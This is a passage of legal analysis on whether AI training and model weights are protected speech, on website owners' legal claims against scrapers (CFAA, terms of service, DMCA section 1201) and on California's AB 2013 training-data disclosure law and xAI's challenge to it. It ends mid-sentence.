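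Almost everything contributes to speech somewhere. Newspapers need electricity, trucks and paper mills, but nobody thinks every rule about paper mills needs First Amendment review. Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* that courts review rules on tools for speech less strictly than rules on speech itself. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that publications used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Court still accepted that newspapers must pay the taxes everyone else pays. A developer therefore has a stronger argument against a rule that singles out training data than against a rule about data in general.

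### Code as speech

Opponents of First Amendment protection say that training is an industrial process and that the weights it produces operate a machine but convey no information to a reader. Courts have considered a similar claim about software since the 1990s, when federal rules required a license to export encryption programs and publishing one online could count as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers used source code, the text that programmers write and read, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court ruled again, so the opinion has no legal force. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger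 v. Daley* (2000), about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects all source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read. But because source code also makes computers do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other even through object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. It still upheld a ban on distributing the program, because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do. It also held that instructions sent only to a computer are never speech.

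The most recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, which publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun makers. On February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". To decide whether code is covered, courts must ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. The company lost because its complaint did not explain enough about its files to answer those questions.

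Defense Distributed had also relied on the statement in *Sorrell* that creating information is speech. Krause called that statement dictum, a remark the Court did not need for its decision, and adopted the narrow reading of *Sorrell*. Her opinion therefore weakens the argument, at least in the Third Circuit, that training is protected simply because it creates information. The company has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (Supreme Court docket, *No. 26-184*, 2026).

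### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the code cases to the parts of a language model. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them in languages such as Python and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which can run to trillions of numbers, because nobody uses those numbers to explain ideas. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something even though its elevator shafts and foundations do not. They also suggest that algorithms a company keeps as its property may get less protection than Bernstein's academic work.

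Part of their support is weaker than they claim. They class weights with object code and say the Ninth Circuit denied that object code is speech. But as Krause noted, the panel in *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about expressive uses. The conclusion about algorithms also protects less than it may seem to, because the right to publish a training program does not by itself give an engineer the right to run it, just as the right to publish a recipe does not exempt a restaurant from the health code.

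Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats algorithms as instructions, which the government may regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and weights as data that represent a body of speech. In his view, rules on the size, design or release of a language model would face strict scrutiny. Salib and two other law professors had objected in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes weights or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the etched surface of a CD or a raw image file either.

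He is right that being unreadable in raw form cannot be decisive. But a CD player returns the song the musicians recorded, whereas a model generally produces new text rather than its training data, and Paradis accepts that weights are far more abstract than ordinary compression. Mark and Scher ask whether people use the file to communicate, while Paradis asks what it was made from. Krause's questions are about use and purpose, so a court that followed her would probably agree with Mark and Scher about most weights.

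Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, considers some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game by calling its object code functional, because players have a right to the game. A ban on weights might likewise violate users' rights if they could not use a model any other way, but most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. Another possible exception is publishing weights to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein rejects the broader argument that sharing a thing is speech because it conveys how the thing works. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he argues that padlocks are not speech, even though handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works.

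A scientist who publishes a small model's weights so that others can test a claim about how it works would have a stronger case for an exception. That use resembles the peer review that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concludes that weights are mainly functional and that sharing them is conduct. That seems right for a company releasing a commercial product, but under Krause's approach the scientist could still prove otherwise.

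A court could protect a developer's gathering and choosing of data, which happen before the weights exist, even if it decides that the weights are not speech.

### Laws aimed at function

Speakers have to obey ordinary laws, including laws against theft and trespass, and people who favor protection for training accept this. Paradis says that copyright and trade secret laws would still apply to language models, and Barthold says a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. The dispute is about when a law that affects training counts as ordinary.

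Courts usually answer with the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case that Judge Coleman applied to Clearview. There the Supreme Court upheld a war protester's conviction under a law against destroying the cards. The test has four parts:

- the government must have the power to pass the law;
- the law must further an important interest;
- that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression;
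- the law must restrict speech no more than the interest requires.

In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on burning draft cards because the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of what anyone meant by burning one. If the government's interest is related to suppressing expression, the *O'Brien* test doesn't apply and the court uses strict scrutiny. Texas lost the flag-burning case for that reason.

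Suppose Congress passes one of the following laws, each of which affects the developer's fourth collection, the posts from public web pages.

| Law | If training is protected | If training is only conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a model on criticism of public officials | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny, because the law targets a viewpoint |
| Nobody may keep more than two copies of any file without its owner's permission | *O'Brien* | Probably rational-basis review |
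| The same limit on copies, but only for AI training | *O'Brien*, or strict scrutiny if Congress is targeting a message | Rational-basis review |

The developer would win against the criticism ban without proving that training is speech, even if the government argued that training is mere computing. Congress would have left developers free to train on praise, and the only plausible reason for treating criticism differently is what the model might later tell people. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government may not single out disfavored messages even among fighting words, a kind of speech it can otherwise ban. An interest in protecting officials from lies would not save the ban, because the ban would also cover true criticism, and libel law already deals with false statements.

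The general limit on copies applies equally to a payroll spreadsheet, a film and a post attacking the president. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution took place, without applying First Amendment scrutiny. If training is only conduct, the government can argue that the same reasoning applies to the developer. If training is protected, the government would have to satisfy *O'Brien*. It could argue that reducing unauthorized copies reduces leaks of private files, an interest that does not depend on the files' content.

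The last part of the test would be harder for the law to meet. Developers make many copies as they clean the data and spread them across machines, but they could get permission or redesign the process. A journalist with a leaked memo or a librarian preserving abandoned websites may not have those options. The limit would also forbid some copies that fair use now permits, which could lead to further review under *Eldred*. Exceptions for journalism, archives and temporary copies would make the law easier to defend, but an exception for posts that support the government would bring back strict scrutiny.

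Some members of Congress might vote for the general limit because they dislike what chatbots say about them. The developer could not win on that alone, since the Court in *O'Brien* refused to strike down an otherwise valid law on the basis of legislators' motives. The developer would have a better argument under *Sorrell* if the motive appeared in the statute itself, as it did in the findings of Vermont's law.

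The undecided question of whether training is protected matters most for the limit that applies only to AI training. That limit mentions no viewpoint, so the developer cannot rely on *R.A.V.*, but it is not a general law either. If training is protected, the developer can compare the limit to Minnesota's tax on ink and paper, and the government must explain why it singled out training when other companies keep as many copies. If training is only conduct, Congress may regulate one industry at a time, as it does with banks and drug makers.

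## Can website owners stop developers from copying public pages?

Congress has not limited how many copies a developer may keep, so website owners have tried to stop the copying with existing laws. Copyright seldom helps them protect users' posts. On X or Reddit, users keep the copyright in their posts and give the site only a non-exclusive license, which does not entitle the site to sue others for infringement. Owners have turned instead to the federal law against hacking, their own terms of service, and the ban on breaking digital locks. If any of these worked without limits, a company could exclude others from information that it did not create and that anyone with a browser can read.

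### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1984, makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It is mainly a criminal law, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. Website owners argued that once they tell a scraper to stay away, any further visit is unauthorized.

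The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. He broke his department's rules, but six justices held that he had not exceeded his access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person violates that part of the law by getting into off-limits files or folders, not by using permitted ones for an improper purpose. Justice Barrett compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. She warned that the government's reading could make an employee a criminal for reading the news on a work computer.

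The Ninth Circuit soon applied this test to public web pages. hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional network, and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ in 2019 in an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration after *Van Buren*. Berzon's second opinion, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), reached the same result. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* reports that the court found the gates test does not apply to information available to the public, because a public page has no gate to lower.

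The ruling settled less than its reputation suggests. The court was reviewing a temporary order and decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", as Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022) notes. In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett had also left open whether a contract or written policy can close off access, or only a technical barrier such as a password. The trial judge ruled in November 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

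On August 4, 2026, the same appeals court declined to extend the CFAA to a shopping agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) lifted an order against the product because only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon, so the customer, rather than Perplexity, gains access. He worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution as accomplices. The opinion offers little help to a developer that scrapes from its own servers, because those servers contact the website directly, so that developer has to rely on *hiQ*.

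### Terms of service

Smith noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Most large sites forbid scraping in those terms, but a site can enforce them only if it shows that the scraper agreed to them.

In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta failed to stop Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, from copying public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Bright Data had accounts on both services, but Meta had no evidence that it had scraped anything except public pages. Judge Edward Chen, who had also handled *hiQ*, ruled that Meta's terms governed what people did as users of its services and did not cover scraping by a logged-out visitor. Meta dropped the suit the following month. Another site could write broader terms, but courts generally enforce online terms only against visitors who had notice of them and did something to accept,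 such as clicking a button.

A few months later Judge Alsup, who would rule on Anthropic's use of books in 2025, gave Bright Data a broader victory. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), he dismissed X's claim that the scraping interfered with its computers because X had not plausibly alleged any real impairment. He also held that copyright law preempted X's claims over copying and selling the posts. X had only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts, yet it wanted to decide who could copy them and to charge for permission. Alsup wrote that this would let X set up "its own private copyright system", taking the choice away from the users who wrote the posts, blocking copying that fair use allows, and restricting material that copyright doesn't protect.

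The best answer to Alsup comes from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which, like *Feist*, concerned telephone listings. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a database of them on disc and put the listings online, although the license in the box limited buyers to noncommercial use. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the Seventh Circuit, enforced the license. He reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who make it, so anyone who found the disc on the street could use the listings. That reasoning suits a boxed product, but it fits a website poorly if every visitor has to accept the same terms before reading a page, because the terms then bind nearly everyone who can get the information, much as a copyright would. The Second Circuit was less willing to enforce such terms, holding in 2022 that copyright law preempted a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics site that accused Google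 of copying its transcriptions.

Reddit has done better so far against Anthropic, which it accuses of scraping posts to train Claude. It brought five state-law claims in California state court, including breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal law preempted Reddit's claims, but a federal judge sent it back to state court on March 30, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons, which include limits on "the method and purpose of access", impairment of Reddit's servers, and Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

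Those reasons suggest how an owner can write terms that avoid the result in *X Corp.* X complained mostly that Bright Data copied and sold posts, while Reddit complains about how Anthropic accessed its site and what Anthropic told it. A promise about how to enter a site differs from a copyright, but a promise about the purpose of a visit is much closer to one, because it can let someone read a page and still forbid them to learn from it. The ruling in Reddit's case decided which court should hear it, so Anthropic can probably raise preemption again as a defense in San Francisco.

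### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), forbids bypassing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Congress had films and software in mind, but website owners now apply it to systems that block bots.

The simplest such system is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages it asks bots to leave alone. A bot can ignore the file. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by doing so. According to Sookman, this was the first such ruling in an AI copyright case.

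Two 2026 rulings on Google's SearchGuard reached different results. Google has used this system since January 2025 to test whether a visitor's browser behaves like a person's and to block most bots. SerpApi, an Austin company, sells Google's search results to businesses. Google and Reddit each accuse SerpApi of disguising its bots as people, and Reddit also sued Perplexity for using SerpApi's tool to get Reddit posts from Google's results.

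On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi over search scraping. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons. Some search results contain nothing copyrighted, and section 1201 of the DMCA does not protect access to those, so Google could not bring that part of the claim again. Where a results page included a licensed picture, Google had not alleged that the picture's owner had authorized Google's access controls. Google refiled in August with details of what it had promised its licensors, but Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed that version too. She gave Google until November 30 to try again and did not decide whether SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

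Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed at the end of July. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found it plausible that some multi-sentence excerpts were creative enough for copyright. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that anyone can read, but Engelmayer compared the system to a door that recognizes residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. He also distinguished the case from Google's because Reddit had described the restrictions in its license to Google rather than merely saying that a license existed. He dismissed Reddit's state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted.

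Engelmayer's comparison to a house fits the bots, but a house contains its owner's belongings, while most of the content behind SearchGuard belongs to neither Google nor Reddit. A bigger problem is that the barrier blocks access to a post's facts along with its wording. Judge Rogers's rule exempts a page only if it has no copyrighted content, and few pages of posts will qualify. Someone collecting a list of closed restaurants must therefore get past the same barrier as someone copying the reviews. Section 1201 can thus give a website owner practical control over facts that *Feist* left free.

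Appeals courts disagree on whether a bypass is illegal if it has no connection to copyright infringement. If a connection is required, a scraper whose copying is fair use may escape liability, which would reduce website owners' control. Engelmayer did not have to decide that question, because he found a sufficient connection.

### When a private claim becomes a speech question

An owner who sues a scraper needs a court to enforce the claim, so the reasoning of *Cohen v. Cowles* applies. A developer that clicks "I agree" on Reddit's terms and then scrapes the site is in much the same position as the newspapers in that case, which lost after breaking their promise to Dan Cohen. The comparison fails for a developer that never saw the terms, because it never meaningfully agreed to restrict itself, and a court enforcing the terms would be imposing the restriction on it.

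*Cohen* also helps with the question of damages, because the Court stressed that Cohen wanted compensation for losing his job, not for injury to his reputation. X tried to go further when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped X posts for reports on hate speech there. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it lost after companies read the reports, but never alleged that the reports were defamatory. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Breyer's reasoning would let a site recover the cost of extra servers from a scraper that broke its promise, but not losses caused by criticism.

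The First Amendment objection is stronger when the government itself threatens to punish a scraper. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), researchers wanted to test whether job and housing websites discriminate by creating fake profiles and recording what the sites showed each one. The sites' terms prohibited this, and the researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA. Judge John Bates, in Washington, D.C., compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. He read the statute as allowing the scraping and let the researchers pursue their First Amendment claim over the fake profiles. In 2020 he decided that the CFAA did not make their plan a crime, so he did not need to rule on the constitutional claim. *Van Buren* has since made such prosecutions less likely.

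Section 1201 has survived the same kind of challenge. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), Matthew Green, a computer security professor, wanted to publish a book explaining how to get around security systems, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device for editing high-definition video. They argued that the law stops too much fair use to be valid. The D.C. Circuit refused to strike it down on its face, because most of what it prohibits has no First Amendment protection and the plaintiffs had not shown enough unlawful applications to outweigh that. The ruling leaves room for a narrower challenge. A researcher who bypasses SearchGuard to study whether search results favor one political party would have a much better case than SerpApi, which resells the results.

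### What owners want to protect

Website owners complain about the cost of scraping. Google estimated that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated requests a day, according to MediaPost's *Google Battles SerpApi Over Scraping*. Owners also worry about losing users' trust. Reddit lets people delete their posts, which Engelmayer thought helps them write candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility, but a scraper's copy remains after they do. Reddit says its licenses include safeguards for users, which a company that scrapes never accepts (SDNY Blog's *Reddit Sues Perplexity AI and Data Scrapers for Industrial Scale Theft*). Finally, owners worry that scraping weakens the incentive to publish. Other AI companies have paid Reddit for posts, and few will keep paying if a scraper sells the same thing for less. An owner that cannot block bots while letting people in may put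 everything behind a password, and casual readers would lose access.

Critics reply that the owners are charging for other people's work. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that Google built its business by scraping the web and that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts. He argues that barriers meant to make AI companies pay also lock out everybody else. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit feared that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may use data they do not own might create "information monopolies". Eric Goldman's blog quotes the passage in *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022).

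Cost is a good reason to limit how fast a bot may load pages, and the claim of trespass to chattels already covers interference with someone's equipment. That claim requires actual or threatened injury to the system, according to a footnote from *hiQ* reproduced on Frederic Borel's blog (2022). Lost license fees are a weaker reason, because people wrote the posts without pay and would probably keep writing them. Trust is the owners' best argument, at least for deleted posts. But it supports a duty to honor deletions better than a right to exclude developers, and Reddit's own licensees may find it just as hard as unlicensed developers to remove a deleted post from a trained model.

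### The posts in the developer's fourth collection

The developer's position depends on how it got the posts.

| How the developer got them | The site's main claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded open pages without an account | Breach of terms it never accepted | The site probably loses, as Meta did |
| Opened an account, accepted the terms, then scraped | Breach of contract | Unsettled: preempted in X's suit, allowed to continue in Reddit's |
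| Disguised its bots to pass a barrier | Section 1201 | The site may win if some posts are creative and it had authority for the lock |
| Used members' logins to reach closed pages after the site objected | CFAA | The site probably wins |

The last row follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case in the Amazon ruling because the Ninth Circuit had assumed that the company itself gained access.

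The claim in the third row could cost the developer the most. Section 1201 allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a million disguised page loads would cost at least $200 million if a court counted each one. The developer could not reduce the damages by showing that it wanted only the facts in the posts. It could avoid the claim by licensing the posts or by gathering the same facts from pages without a barrier.

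The developer might instead buy the posts from a scraper. Perplexity argued that merely buying scraped data does not violate section 1201, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer did not accept that defense because Reddit had alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself. A developer that bought a finished file and had no part in making it would have a better argument. It could also cite *Bartnicki*, in which the radio host had not recorded the call he broadcast. But that ruling protected the publication of a conversation on a public issue, and a company that buys a billion posts to train a model has not yet published anything.

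## May the government make developers disclose their training data?

An AI developer can license the posts it trains on, scrape them, or buy them from a scraper, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Writers may not know whether they have anyone to sue, and patients can't tell whether a chatbot's medical information came from journals or forum posts. Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers to publicly describe their training data. xAI sued to stop the law and lost the first ruling. Courts have been more willing to uphold laws that make a company disclose plain facts about its own product than laws that make it disclose its opinions or facts about other people.

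### Why a disclosure duty counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled for a driver whom New Hampshire had prosecuted for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. The Court recognized a "right to refrain from speaking at all". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which argues for businesses in court, applies that phrase to disclosure laws in general. It adds that such laws pry into private matters, can take trade secrets, and let politicians tell voters they took action.

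The First Amendment's protection against compelled speech also covers statements of fact. North Carolina once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached the charities. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down that rule even though the required figure was true. It reasoned that making people say something they otherwise would not say changes the content of their speech. A disclosure law is therefore content-based and faces strict scrutiny unless the government can show that one of two milder tests for commercial speech, *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, applies.

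Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement for women injured by the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him partly for this omission, which violated its disclosure rules. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because customers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding accurate facts about his own terms.

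The lenient *Zauderer* test covers only plain, uncontroversial facts about the speaker's own goods or services, and most disclosure laws that qualify for it survive. The stricter *Central Hudson* test requires the state to justify how much disclosure it demands.

### Facts, opinions and controversy

Legislators could rely on *Zauderer* fairly safely until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Justice Clarence Thomas called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice also described the state's services, not the centers' own, and California could have advertised those services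 itself.

A second notice required unlicensed centers to state a fact about themselves, that they had no license. The Court held that this requirement was too burdensome. Thomas gave the example of a billboard reading "Choose Life", which would have had to carry 29 words from the government in as many as 13 languages. But he wrote that the Court did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products".

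In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered another California law, which required social media companies to report regularly on how they handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. According to the brief of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, the court accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but objected to making a platform restate those policies in the state's categories, because that would reveal the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

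The same court blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that the reports required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that judges have also treated disclosures as controversial when scientists disagree about them. The Ninth Circuit rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when some foods are cooked, and about the weedkiller glyphosate. Yet in 2019 it had let Berkeley require shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines.

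### How far *Zauderer* reaches

Judges disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising that might mislead. On the broad view, it governs any compelled statement of plain facts about a company's own product, whatever the government's legitimate purpose. Appeals courts have used it to uphold calorie counts on menus, disposal labels on lamps containing mercury, and country-of-origin labels on meat. The Court's 1985 reasoning supports this view because it relied on the value of information to consumers, and a calorie count informs diners even if no restaurant has misled them.

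Businesses often argue for a narrow reading of *Zauderer*, under which the state may require disclosures only to correct misleading advertisements. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules under *Zauderer* only in that setting, including in a 2010 case about bankruptcy lawyers. Supporters of the narrow reading fear that a broader rule would let officials attach their own message to any product by choosing which facts its seller must stress. Justice Thomas wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer* altogether when a suitable case arises.

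The narrow view is hard to reconcile with what the Court said in *NIFLA* about commercial products. In *Moody*, the majority also cited *Zauderer* when it told the lower courts how to review rules requiring social media companies to explain why they removed posts. The Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* applied to Berkeley's phone warning, which had nothing to do with deception. That decision binds federal trial judges in California, including the judge who heard xAI's case.

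### What California asks for

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024. It requires the developer of any generative AI system available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system, covering at least twelve topics. The developer with the five collections might fill in the twelve topics as follows.

| Topics the summary must cover | What the developer might write |
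|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them | County property registers, public web pages, and pharmacy records leased from a data miner |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | The news reports help it answer questions about current events |
| Number of data points, as a range if necessary; types of data points | Two to three billion posts and photographs |
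| Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Yes, including news articles and photographs |
| Whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information | Yes to the first, no to the second |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Removed duplicate pages to speed up training |
| When it collected the data; when it first used them | Collected 2019–2025, first used in March 2024 |
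| Whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates | Yes, for practice questions |

The law reaches back to systems released since 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and national defense systems sold only to federal bodies. It does not require developers to disclose the data themselves, the source code or a list of individual works, so it requires less than its critics sometimes suggest. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from one of her drawings would get at most the name of a dataset and a time period to check.

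### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The next day xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

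In this suit, the developer treats information as property. A company that scrapes public posts relies on the free-information default when someone objects, but xAI claims to own the description of what it gathered. Even if that description is a trade secret, that does not mean the state may never ask for it.

xAI asked Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Riverside, for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the suit continued. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win. xAI made three claims, and on March 4, 2026, Bernal refused the order on all of them. He did find that xAI was entitled to sue, because California would not promise to leave it alone.

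xAI's first claim was that the law took its property without payment. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI argued both that the state was seizing its secrets outright and that the state was imposing conditions that destroyed most of their value. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the complaint too general. In it, xAI admitted that many developers use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its own were unusual in content or size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

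xAI can repair that gap by describing its secrets to the judge under seal. Its harder problem is *Monsanto*, which protected a company's data only where the company could reasonably expect secrecy. A developer that releases a new model in California today knows about the law. For a model it released in 2022, it has a much better claim to payment.

xAI came closest to succeeding with its second claim, compelled speech. Bernal read the law as requiring developers to speak directly to the public, which triggers strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit unless the speech is commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial, because it gives people facts they can use to choose among models. xAI also argued that California really wanted to root out biased data and so change what models say. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*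 reproduces Bernal's answer that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from any legislator or from the statute, and that people may have ordinary reasons to ask about training data. For example, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether the model learned from medical data.

Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, which requires California to prove more than *Zauderer* does. He said that he might be inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. That reason is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley phone case. He thought it "strains credulity" to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but he left open whether such summaries help people with important decisions and whether the state had demanded more than it needed.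 He therefore found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning later, but not a likelihood.

xAI's third claim was that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is incomplete. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that a law with an incomplete list may still be clear enough.

### The appeal

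In May 2026, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California answered in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

xAI's main argument is that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and a dataset summary proposes nothing. The company also has no commercial reason to publish one and would prefer not to. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, replied that a tobacco company has no commercial reason to print health warnings either. A rule that depended on the seller's wishes would exempt exactly the facts that sellers want to hide. The brief compared the summary to a list of ingredients, and noted that xAI's own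 lawyer had made the same comparison at the February hearing when arguing that its data were secret.

The comparison to food labels helps the state, but xAI could also use it. Cereal boxes list ingredients because some of them make people ill, and shoppers with a peanut allergy know to avoid peanuts. Few users would know how to use the fact that a model was trained on two billion web pages. In 1996 the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest. California will need evidence that its training data summaries serve a stronger purpose, such as helping hospitals or schools choose a model. xAI can also argue that a summary vague enough to protect its secrets would be too vague to help anyone.

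xAI's other argument compares the summaries to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It points to two of the twelve topics, which ask how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. Its opponents say that nobody argues about why developers remove duplicates. Some cleaning is less neutral, though. A developer that removes websites it regards as propaganda would be revealing an editorial judgment if it explained why. Because the law lets the developer choose its own words and keep them general, this problem looks too small to bring down the statute. A court could also block those two questions and keep the other ten.

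The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting California from an organization that usually defends speakers against the government. The organization argued that courts should review a law less strictly when it helps accurate facts about products reach the public, and that xAI had shown no undue burden on its speech.

Nine days before the argument, another panel of the Ninth Circuit decided a case that bears directly on xAI's. *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* concerned two California laws on climate disclosure. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how the majority divided them:

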